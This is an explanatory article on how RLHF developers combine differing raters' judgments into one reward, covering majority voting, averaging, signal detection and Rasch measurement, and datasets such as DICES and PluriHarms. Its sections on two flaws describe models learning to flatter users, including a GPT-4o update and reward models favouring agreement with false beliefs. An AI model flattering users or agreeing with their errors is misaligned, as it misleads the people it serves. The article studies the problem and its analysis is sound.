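# Whose sensitivity should set the reward when raters tolerate different things

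## How several people's ratings become one reward

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next words across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained imitates whatever the text contained, including abuse and nonsense. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this later training relies on human raters who judge the model's responses. The developers then adjust the model to write more of what the raters liked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

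Raters have different thresholds for objecting. One rater may find a sentence in a response manipulative, or just badly written, while four others do not object to it. The developer trains only one model, so the five raters' judgments of the response have to be combined into one training signal. The procedure for combining them is called the *aggregation rule*, and it determines how much a lone objection counts.

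### From a rating to a changed model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest version of RLHF into four steps. First, raters judge some responses. If several people judged the same response, the developer merges their judgments. The developer then builds a reward model from the results and uses it to retrain the language model.

A rater can score a response, say from 1 to 5, or give it a yes-or-no flag, like the thumbs-down button in a chat window. A rater can also compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the scores as supplementary data. Lambert adds that developers use preferences where there is no right answer. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it cannot check which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.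 Nor can it check many judgments of harm or most judgments of writing.

A *reward model* is trained on human ratings to take a prompt and a response and return one number, the response's score. Developers need it because the later training produces far more responses than people could read. When the ratings are comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Lambert points out that this one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with traces of the rater's culture and of the interface the rater used.

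OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step plainly. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Production systems use several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but developers using them must still decide what to do when raters disagree.

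### A panel of five raters

In an invented example, five raters judge four responses. Each response has a *seriousness*, meaning how bad its flaw is, on a scale that all raters are assumed to share. Each rater has a *tolerance threshold* and flags any response whose seriousness exceeds it, so a strict rater has a low threshold. The five thresholds are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

| Response | Seriousness | Thresholds of the raters who flag it | Flags |
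| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | none | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 6.5 | 2, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 9 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |

Nobody objects to the first response and everybody objects to the fourth, so sensible rules will all agree on those two. Most raters object to the third. The second response is the hard case because only the strictest rater flags it.

The flaw in this panel is real, because the example assigns it a seriousness of 4. A developer who sees only the ratings cannot know this, because the panel would also give one yes and four noes if one rater personally disliked a harmless phrase.

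### Open and silent aggregation

The developer can combine the ratings explicitly, before training, by computing one label from the five judgments of the second response and giving the reward model only that label. Coyne distinguishes a yes/no label set by majority rule, which would mark the second response as unflawed, from a label that records the share of raters who objected, which would be 20%. Individual ratings can be lost in this step. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of raters on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, but could not because the dataset contains only merged scores, with no record of which rater gave which score.

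Training can also average the raters' judgments without anyone choosing to. Suppose the developer trains on all five judgments of the second response as separate examples. The reward model then receives the same text five times, labeled "flawed" once and "fine" four times. It has no information about which rater gave which label, and it can return only one number for the text. Under the usual training losses, the best fit is 0.2, the fraction of raters who labeled the response "flawed".

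The unstated rule for combining ratings is harder to see when raters give comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one reward model to many people's pooled comparisons amounts to using a particular voting rule, whose results can differ from an average because the developer combines the raters' data anonymously. Their example is an imaginary chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

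Both practices assume that disagreement between raters is noise. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard pipeline as assuming that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) say this approach treats pooled comparisons as readings of one shared preference and attributes disagreement to random variation. They think this is reasonable when the disagreement comes from error and fragile when it doesn't. The five raters on the panel all apply their thresholds perfectly, so they disagree only because their thresholds differ.

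The rule for combining ratings measurably affects the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They prepared the toxicity ratings for training in five ways: keeping every rating separately, taking the majority vote, keeping only the items on which all raters agreed, using the first rater's score alone, and using the rounded average. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than taking the majority vote did. The prompts all concerned gender, so the size of that effect may not carry over to other subjects. Ali and colleagues describe the version with every rating as data without aggregation, which is true of the dataset, but training a single model on it still combines the ratings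 into one way of behaving.

### One to three raters per item

The panel has five raters judge every item, which is more than is typical. Jha notes that in PRISM, a large public collection of rated conversations, one participant rates each conversation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per comparison, so it discarded most of one dataset, in which most comparisons had a single labeler. Chua and colleagues assigned three people to each prompt, and responses in Ali and colleagues' study had 3.1 raters on average. MultiPref is unusual in having four raters, two crowdworkers and two experts, for each of its 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref in its experiments but kept only one of the four judgments per comparison, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

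When few people rate each response, whether the flaw in the second response gets recorded depends partly on chance. If one randomly chosen member of the five-member panel rates it, there is a one in five chance that the strict rater will be chosen and the flaw marked. With three randomly chosen raters, the chance of including the strict one rises to 60%. No rule for combining ratings can give weight to an objection from someone who never saw the response. Over thousands of similar responses with one rating each, the luck evens out, and the flaw is marked about a fifth of the time. A reward model fitted to those ratings can benefit from this only if it can detect that the responses share a flaw.

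The rater is increasingly another language model. Coyne describes this practice, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as much cheaper than human rating and about as good or better on benchmarks. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that model judges are also replacing human evaluators. Using a model doesn't settle whose threshold to use, because the model's ratings also reflect a threshold. Jha tested three models and found that all three agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

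### Why training magnifies small differences

The second response has a moderate flaw that four in five raters do not mind. Its score still matters, because training on the reward model's scores shapes how the trained model responds to every similar prompt.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive how far the shift goes when training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Take two possible responses to a prompt. The odds say how many times more often the model gives one than the other, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. At the optimum:

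log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (reward gap ÷ penalty strength)

Dividing by the penalty strength magnifies the reward gap. With a strength of 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, and because it is added to the log odds, its effect on the odds is exponential.

An example with invented numbers shows the scale. The starting model can answer a prompt cleanly or with the second response's flaw, and it gives the flawed version 5% of the time. Raters like the flawed version slightly more, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means they prefer it 57% of the time. The example compares an aggregation rule that subtracts nothing for the strict rater's flag with one that subtracts 0.5.

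| | Flawed responses before training | After, penalty strength 0.1 | After, penalty strength 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flag costs nothing (gap +0.3) | 5% | 51% | 96% |
| The flag costs 0.5 (gap −0.2) | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A half-point difference in reward determines whether a flaw appears in nearly every answer or in one answer out of a thousand.

Developers sometimes use the reward model in a simpler way, by having the language model write N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that this best-of-N selection similarly magnifies a rewarded flaw, but the effect depends on how the responses rank rather than on the size of the score gaps. If the flawed version always scores even slightly above the clean one, a model that produces the flaw 5% of the time will show it in 56% of its selected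 answers at N = 16 and in 96% at N = 64.

Both calculations are idealized. Shapira and colleagues caution that real reward models learn from limited data and that real training only approximates the optimum. The starting model also has to produce the flaw occasionally, because reweighting has almost no effect if the flawed response hardly ever occurs. Mild flaws usually meet that condition.

### Two flaws of this kind

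Flattery can do harm that most raters would miss or tolerate. A reply that takes the user's side a little too warmly does small damage, most raters would let it pass, and the user probably enjoys it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had learned to flatter users throughout, even validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, then began withdrawing the update three days after the release. The episode doesn't directly test an aggregation rule, because OpenAI overruled its testers in a launch meeting rather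 than by merging labels. It does resemble a rating panel in which a few sensitive judges object, the majority is content, and the flaw becomes serious through repetition.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above correction. They took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made the model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

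OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a reader who flagged it would have seemed fussy. But after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score responses with the creature words above responses to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not say whether the signal was based on human ratings, so the case is evidence that a reward can magnify a habit, but not of how several raters' votes combine.

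The goblin case is also evidence that a flaw can spread beyond the responses in which it was rewarded. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and OpenAI applied the reward only there. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy prompt. This is probably partly because developers reuse a model's own outputs as training examples, so a tic that becomes common in one round of training appears in the examples for the next. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

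## Strictness, discernment and noise

On the panel of five, the strictest rater was right to flag the second response. In practice, a rater who flags a lot may notice flaws that others miss, may see the same flaws but object sooner, or may flag carelessly. People call all of these raters "sensitive", but a developer has reason to give extra weight to one who notices more and not to one who flags carelessly.

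### Two meanings of "sensitive"

Signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception, separates strictness from discernment. An observer reports a signal when the evidence on a trial passes a threshold. For a rater, the evidence is how bad a response seems. Flawed responses seem worse than clean ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so wherever the rater sets the threshold, some flawed responses fall below it and some clean ones land above it.

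Two proportions summarize the rater's performance. The hit rate H is the share of flawed responses that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of clean responses that the rater flags. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discernment is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average flawed response and the average clean one, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two groups, and is negative for a strict rater and positive for a tolerant one. The technical name for d′ is "sensitivity", although in everyday speech a "sensitive" rater is often just a strict one.

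In an invented example, three raters judge the same 200 responses, of which 100 are flawed.

| Rater | Flawed responses flagged | Clean responses flagged | Total flags | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 95 | 50 | 145 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

A and B flag equally often, so a developer who only counts flags cannot tell them apart. But 80% of A's flags are on flawed responses, compared with 60% of B's. C is about as discerning as A but much stricter. It catches 15 more flaws than A but also raises 30 more false alarms, so a flag from C is weaker evidence of a flaw (66% of C's flags are on flawed responses, compared with 80% of A's).

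Overall accuracy can hide the difference too. Dong and colleagues studied language models deciding whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, two models had nearly the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often wrongly. The researchers could also shift a model's threshold for using the tool by adjusting its internal activations, without significantly changing its discernment. These models weren't rating responses, but the result suggests that a language model's threshold can change separately from its discernment.

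The criterion depends on the mix of examples. If most of the clean responses are borderline, the same rater raises more false alarms and looks stricter. Strictness scores are therefore comparable only between raters who judged the same responses or responses on a common scale. The formulas above also assume that the two groups are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where the signal group varies more, as flaws plausibly do, since they range from a clumsy phrase to dangerous advice. That version needs more than yes-or-no answers, such as ratings on a graded scale, where each point works as an additional threshold.

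### The Rasch model

Signal detection theory requires an answer key, because computing a hit rate requires knowing which responses are flawed. Rasch measurement theory, a family of methods from psychological and educational testing, instead uses the ratings alone to estimate both how serious each item is and how readily each rater objects.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labeled by answering ten questions, or "items", about each comment. The questions range from whether the comment is respectful to whether it calls for mass killing, and nearly all have five possible answers. The many-facet Rasch model predicts how a rater chooses between two neighboring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

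log-odds of the more hateful answer = comment score − item difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

- The comment score is how hateful the comment is. It plays the part that seriousness plays on the panel.
- The item difficulty is how much hatefulness it takes to get a yes to that question. "This comment is insulting" has a lower difficulty than "this comment calls for violence".
- The rater severity is how much hatefulness this rater needs before choosing the higher answer.
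- The step threshold is how hard it is to move up to that particular answer from the one below.

If a comment has a score of 1.5, and the item difficulty and step threshold are both 0.5, a rater with severity 0 has log-odds of 0.5 and picks the more hateful of the two answers 62% of the time. The probability falls to 38% at severity 1 and rises to 82% at severity −1.

Rater severity in Sachdeva and Boudol's equation is therefore the tolerance threshold, and a high "severity" means a *tolerant* rater. The word makes sense in an exam, where a severe examiner gives low marks, but on a scale of hatefulness a low mark means the rater judged the comment less hateful. The two senses are easy to confuse. Sachdeva and Boudol define the term as above, yet in one caption they describe a model whose severity has risen as "a stricter rater".

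The equation has no term for discernment. It assumes that every rater's answers change equally steeply with the comment score, so a rater who answers erratically shows up only as a poor fit. Rasch practitioners treat a poor fit as information about the rater, the question or the concept, and don't adjust the equation to remove it.

### Language models on the human scale

To see where language models would fall among the human raters, Sachdeva and Boudol took 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from people. They then gave nine language models the same questions and estimated only the models' severities and step thresholds.

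All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human. Their severity scores, where lower means stricter, ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, a difference that triples the odds of choosing the more hateful answer. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more tolerant, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity score and a general capability index.

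A developer who replaces human raters with one of these models would probably get stricter ratings on this kind of content. How much stricter depends partly on the prompt. The prompt described each model as "a tool for identifying and characterizing hate speech", which may have encouraged it to label content as hateful. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became more tolerant, and the change was significant for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of an answer indicating more hate fell by a factor of 1.84.

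The models also agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. That isn't evidence of greater discernment, because raters can agree closely while using a scale badly. On the questions about violence, dehumanization and genocide, the estimated steps between answers came out in the wrong order, so a higher answer did not reliably require a more hateful comment.

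### Discernment on a graded scale

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of discernment, "responsiveness to severity", for raters who score harm from 0 to 4. Severity here means how serious the item is, whereas in the Rasch model it means how strict the rater is.

A responsive rater has two properties, ordering and discrimination. Ordering means that the higher the rater's score, the more likely the item is to be truly serious, whatever level counts as serious. Discrimination means that items above a given level of seriousness tend to get higher scores than items below it.

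A rater can be discerning at the ends of the scale but not in the middle. Suppose that 5% of the items a rater scores 0 are unsafe, as are 20% of the items at each score from 1 to 3 and 90% of those scored 4. This rater separates the worst items from the harmless ones, but an item scored 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1. A reward model trained on these scores would learn distinctions in the middle of the scale that don't correspond to any difference in safety.

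Mishra and colleagues measure ordering by checking whether the share of unsafe items rises from each score to the next, and they apply a penalty where it falls. Their measure of discrimination is roughly the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. In their data, standard statistics such as rank correlation tracked discrimination closely but mostly did not capture ordering.

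True seriousness can't be observed, so both measures need a reference. Mishra and colleagues tried two references on a set of AI-generated images: the judgments of trained raters following written guidelines, and the judgments of the rest of the crowd. The choice of reference changed which groups looked discerning. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest ordering scores when compared with the trained raters, while groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when compared with the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may not recognize harm the way historically marginalized groups do, and that the written guidelines may cover those groups' perspective better.

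A rater who correctly sees a problem that the reference misses will get a low score, just as a careless rater would. This seriously limits any attempt to find the most discerning raters by statistics alone. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups. They recommend looking at the items on which a low-scoring group departs from the reference, to find out whether the group is seeing something distinctive.

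### Who differs in DICES

DICES, a dataset of safety judgments, has far more raters per item than usual. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, leaving 104 judgments of every conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and any yes counted as that rater's judgment that the conversation was unsafe.

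Safety experts judged the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, only the experts found the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. The majority may have missed real problems in that 30%, but the same lopsided split would occur if the experts saw nothing extra and had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe.

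Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for demographic patterns in the ratings of these conversations and 990 others, with 252 raters in all. They estimated a separate baseline for each rater so that one unusually strict person would not be mistaken for a demographic pattern. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference alone, but combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were much less likely than White raters to rate one safe. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings declined with age.

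In some versions of the analysis, Homan and colleagues also let raters differ in how strongly they responded to the seriousness of a conversation. These versions predicted the ratings slightly better, which is modest evidence that raters did differ in this way, as well as in how much they flagged overall.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked instead whether the members of a group share a view. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 suggests a shared perspective. They also shuffled the raters' demographic labels to see how large a ratio chance could produce. They found that some groups differed systematically from the other raters. White men, for example, were more likely to rate conversations safe, according to a summary in *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024).

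Movva and colleagues also found that a group label reveals little about one person. They measured how closely each DICES rater's judgments tracked those of GPT-4. Raters within a single race and gender group often varied as much on this measure as the whole pool did, and sometimes more.

Studies of other material had similar results. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) collected harm scores for about 1,000 AI-generated images from 630 people. Women gave an average of 1.08 on the 0–4 scale and men 0.85, but a randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about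 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% once the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation came from the prompts, which left little for traits to explain. Even so, a developer who wants strict or discerning raters would do better to measure individuals than to recruit by group.

### Three sources of disagreement

A person can be strict about one subject and relaxed about another, so a single number for strictness is often not enough. A rater's score can be split into four parts:

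score = item's average + rater's level + rater-by-item difference + occasion noise

Suppose a prompt averages 40 on a 0–100 harm scale and one rater gives it 70. Across all prompts, this rater scores 10 points above the pool, so 10 of the extra 30 points come from the rater's overall level. If the rater would average 65 over many judgments of this prompt, another 15 points are a stable reaction to it. The last 5 are noise that would change on another day.

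| Part | What it means | What a developer needs to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater's level | The rater is strict or tolerant about everything | Many items per rater, on a common scale |
| Rater-by-item difference | The rater reacts more or less than usual to certain content | Repeated ratings of the same item by the same rater |
| Occasion noise | Mood, haste, a misreading, or no real opinion | The same repeated ratings |

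The raters in the panel of five differ only in strictness. Real raters also differ in discernment and noise, but most datasets cannot separate those two because nobody rates the same thing twice.

The rater-by-item part is the hardest to interpret because it includes both special knowledge and personal quirks. Homan and colleagues give the example of a user who proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Among the DICES raters, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called this unsafe. Their reaction differs from a quirk, such as a dislike of exclamation marks, because many people share it and can give a reason for it, but the arithmetic does not separate the two.

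Language models also have rater-by-item differences. Sachdeva and Boudol tested every pairing of their nine models with the ten questions and found that 30 of the 90 departed significantly from the model's general strictness. All nine were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, and they were generally less likely to call one dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models.

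In a study by Movva and colleagues, GPT-4 was likewise stricter than most people on some conversations and more lenient on others. It rated 27 DICES conversations as safe when most people had called them unsafe, typically because the chatbot gave bland advice on a medical, legal or personal matter. It rated 21 as unsafe when most people had called them safe, typically because the chatbot stereotyped a group or failed to object to a hateful remark.

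Whether experts or the crowd are stricter depends on the material. In DICES, the experts were stricter. Rastogi and colleagues report that 25% of the images were rated safe by most experts but unsafe by the diverse raters, who objected particularly to bias and stereotypes.

Occasion noise can be very large. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person in the PRISM dataset had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also compared pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of cases a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Some of these gaps may be reactions to the change in wording rather than pure noise.

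In the DICES ratings, Movva and colleagues found that the median rater's answers correlated at 0.51 with the pool's average. Squaring this gives 0.26, a rough estimate that about a quarter of the variation in a typical rater's answers follows the common ranking of conversations. Correlation largely ignores how strict a rater is overall, so the other three quarters are mostly personal reactions, noise and the coarseness of yes-or-no answers. An average of three random raters correlated at 0.72 with the consensus, and the averages of two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.95. A second crowd half the size of the pool would therefore produce nearly the same average, but it could also repeat any mistake that most people make.

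When ratings are noisy, a single flag may not come from the strictest rater or point to a real flaw. Suppose each member of the panel misjudges seriousness by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. At least one of the four more tolerant raters now flags the second response 47% of the time, though none of them ever did without noise. The nearly flawless first response gets at least one flag from the panel 33% of the time.

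### Are consistent raters stricter?

If strict raters were also the most consistent, screening out inconsistent raters could leave a developer with a stricter panel. Ghafouri and colleagues report such a link in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores. They counted raters with a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so treating all raters alike biases the result toward leniency.

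The correlation is strong, but the ratio is a questionable measure of consistency because it does not compare repeated judgments of the same prompt. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to cover the whole range from benign to plainly harmful, so prompts on one theme can differ greatly in seriousness. A rater who gives 15 to a worried question about self-harm and 90 to a request for methods is discerning but gets a higher ratio, while a rater who gives 95 to anything that mentions self-harm gets a ratio near zero. Some of the "consistent" raters may be strict because they react to the topic rather than the request.

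The top of the scale could also create a false link, because scores that crowd toward 100 have little room to vary. The effect is weak in the middle of the scale. The largest possible standard deviation is 50 points for a rater who averages 50, 48 for one who averages 63, and 22 for one who averages 95. Dividing by the rater's own overall variance also helps guard against a false link, because crowding shrinks that variance too.

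The protection fails if ratings for some themes cluster at the end of the scale more than others. Suppose three raters are perfectly consistent and rank ten prompts identically. Five prompts are mild, with seriousness from 10 to 50, and five are serious, from 50 to 90. The middle rater reports these values exactly. The strict rater adds 30 and the tolerant rater subtracts 30, but scores cannot go below 0 or above 100.

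| Rater | Average score | Inconsistency ratio, serious prompts | Inconsistency ratio, mild prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerant | 23 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Strict | 77 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

On the serious prompts, the strict rater looks three times as consistent as the tolerant one, although both are perfectly consistent. On the mild prompts, the pattern reverses. The limits of the scale could therefore produce a negative correlation if the themes in the analysis consisted mainly of serious prompts. However, Li and colleagues aimed 64% of their prompts at the middle of the harm range and only 1% at the top. A ceiling effect probably explains at most part of the −0.65 correlation, but the reported figures are not enough to determine how much. Recalculating the correlation separately for mild and serious themes would test this directly.

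Careless answering could also contribute. Someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50. If attentive raters average more than that, the careless ones will look permissive without having a tolerant threshold.

Ghafouri and colleagues also overstate the effect of filtering. They write that removing the inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the mean ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves of the pool. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the pool's average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

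They also write that this filter reverses the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind that claim, described in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters, took the majority verdict with 50 as the cutoff for harmful, and compared the results with those from the full pool. Drawing only from the consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent raters changed it on 11. Out of 150 prompts, those are 11.3% and 7.3%. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, even though they come from opposite filters. Unless the simulation left out many of the prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts, not 18.6%. Some of those changes may be unrelated to consistency, because drawing from a random half of the raters would also reverse the verdict on some prompts where opinion is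 nearly evenly split.

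## Majority voting and averaging

Developers usually combine several people's ratings of a response by majority vote or by averaging. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, calls the results hard and soft labels. A *hard label* is the answer that most raters gave, and is more common. A *soft label* records the share of raters who gave each answer. When raters give numbers instead of yes-or-no flags, the mean score is the equivalent of a soft label.

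### The two rules on the panel

| Response | Seriousness | Flags | Majority label | Mean flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 of 5 | fine | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 1 of 5 | fine | 0.2 |
| Third | 6.5 | 3 of 5 | flawed | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 9 | 5 of 5 | flawed | 1 |

Majority voting gives the first and second responses the same label, so training on those labels doesn't teach a reward model to score the clean one higher. The label changes only when seriousness passes 6, the middle rater's threshold. Moving the strictest rater's threshold from 2 to 0 or 5.9 wouldn't change any majority label. Majority voting protects the developer against a rater with strange objections, but it also discards a discerning rater's objections.

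The mean flag rate turns five yes-or-no answers into a coarse scale of seriousness, because more raters object as a flaw gets worse. Any response with a seriousness between 2 and 5, for example, gets the same rate of 0.2.

Whether a penalty of 0.2 is enough depends on how many points of reward the developer subtracts for a unanimous objection. In the earlier example, a flawed answer had a reward advantage of 0.3 and appeared 5% of the time before training. If the developer subtracts 1 point for a unanimous objection, one flag in five leads to a deduction of 0.2, and the flawed answer keeps an advantage of 0.1. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training raises its frequency to 13%. The advantage disappears only if the deduction for a unanimous objection is at least 1.5 points. Under majority voting, the frequency rises to 51% whatever the size of that deduction, because the label contains no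 objection.

Majority voting discards a lone objection even in smaller panels. When a group of three includes the panel's strictest rater, the other two always outvote that rater on the second response. Averaging over the same group gives the response a flag rate of one third, so the objection still counts.

A developer can also lose a minority's objection before averaging the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes collecting up to five ratings per response and keeping only the three that agreed most. If the five ratings were yes-or-no flags, the three kept would always match the majority, so averaging them would give the same result as a majority vote. HelpSteer2 uses graded scores, which makes the effect less absolute, but the filter still removes the ratings that differ most from the rest.

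### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, the theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
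- Independence: whether one voter is right has no statistical connection with whether another is.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right grows with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

The competence premise fails when flaws are subtle. If each rater has only a 30% chance of noticing a real flaw, then by the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

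| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |

The mean flag rate does not have this problem. Its expected value is 0.3 for a panel of any size, and more raters only make the measurement more precise. (If one flag were enough, five raters would catch the flaw 83% of the time, though they would also raise more false alarms.)

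Raters can be right most of the time and still miss most subtle flaws. Suppose that 90% of responses are easy to judge, and each rater is right about 95% of those. The other 10% have a subtle flaw that each rater notices 30% of the time. Each rater is then right 88.5% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 91.5% of the time but catches only 16% of the subtle flaws, a problem that a developer who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss. As the panel grows, overall accuracy approaches 90%, because the majority judges nearly every easy response correctly and misses nearly every subtle flaw.

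The example also breaks the independence premise. A response that one rater misjudges is probably one of the subtle ones, so the other raters are more likely to misjudge it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who don't influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. Independence becomes plausible once the analysis accounts for those common causes, but in some misleading circumstances most voters will be wrong. Raters usually share written guidelines and an interface. If the guidelines never mention manipulative flattery, many raters are likely to miss it together.

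The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. There is one when raters judge whether a response contains a false statement, but there may not be one when they judge whether a slightly manipulative sentence is bad enough to penalize. In that case, adding raters only measures more precisely what most raters tolerate.

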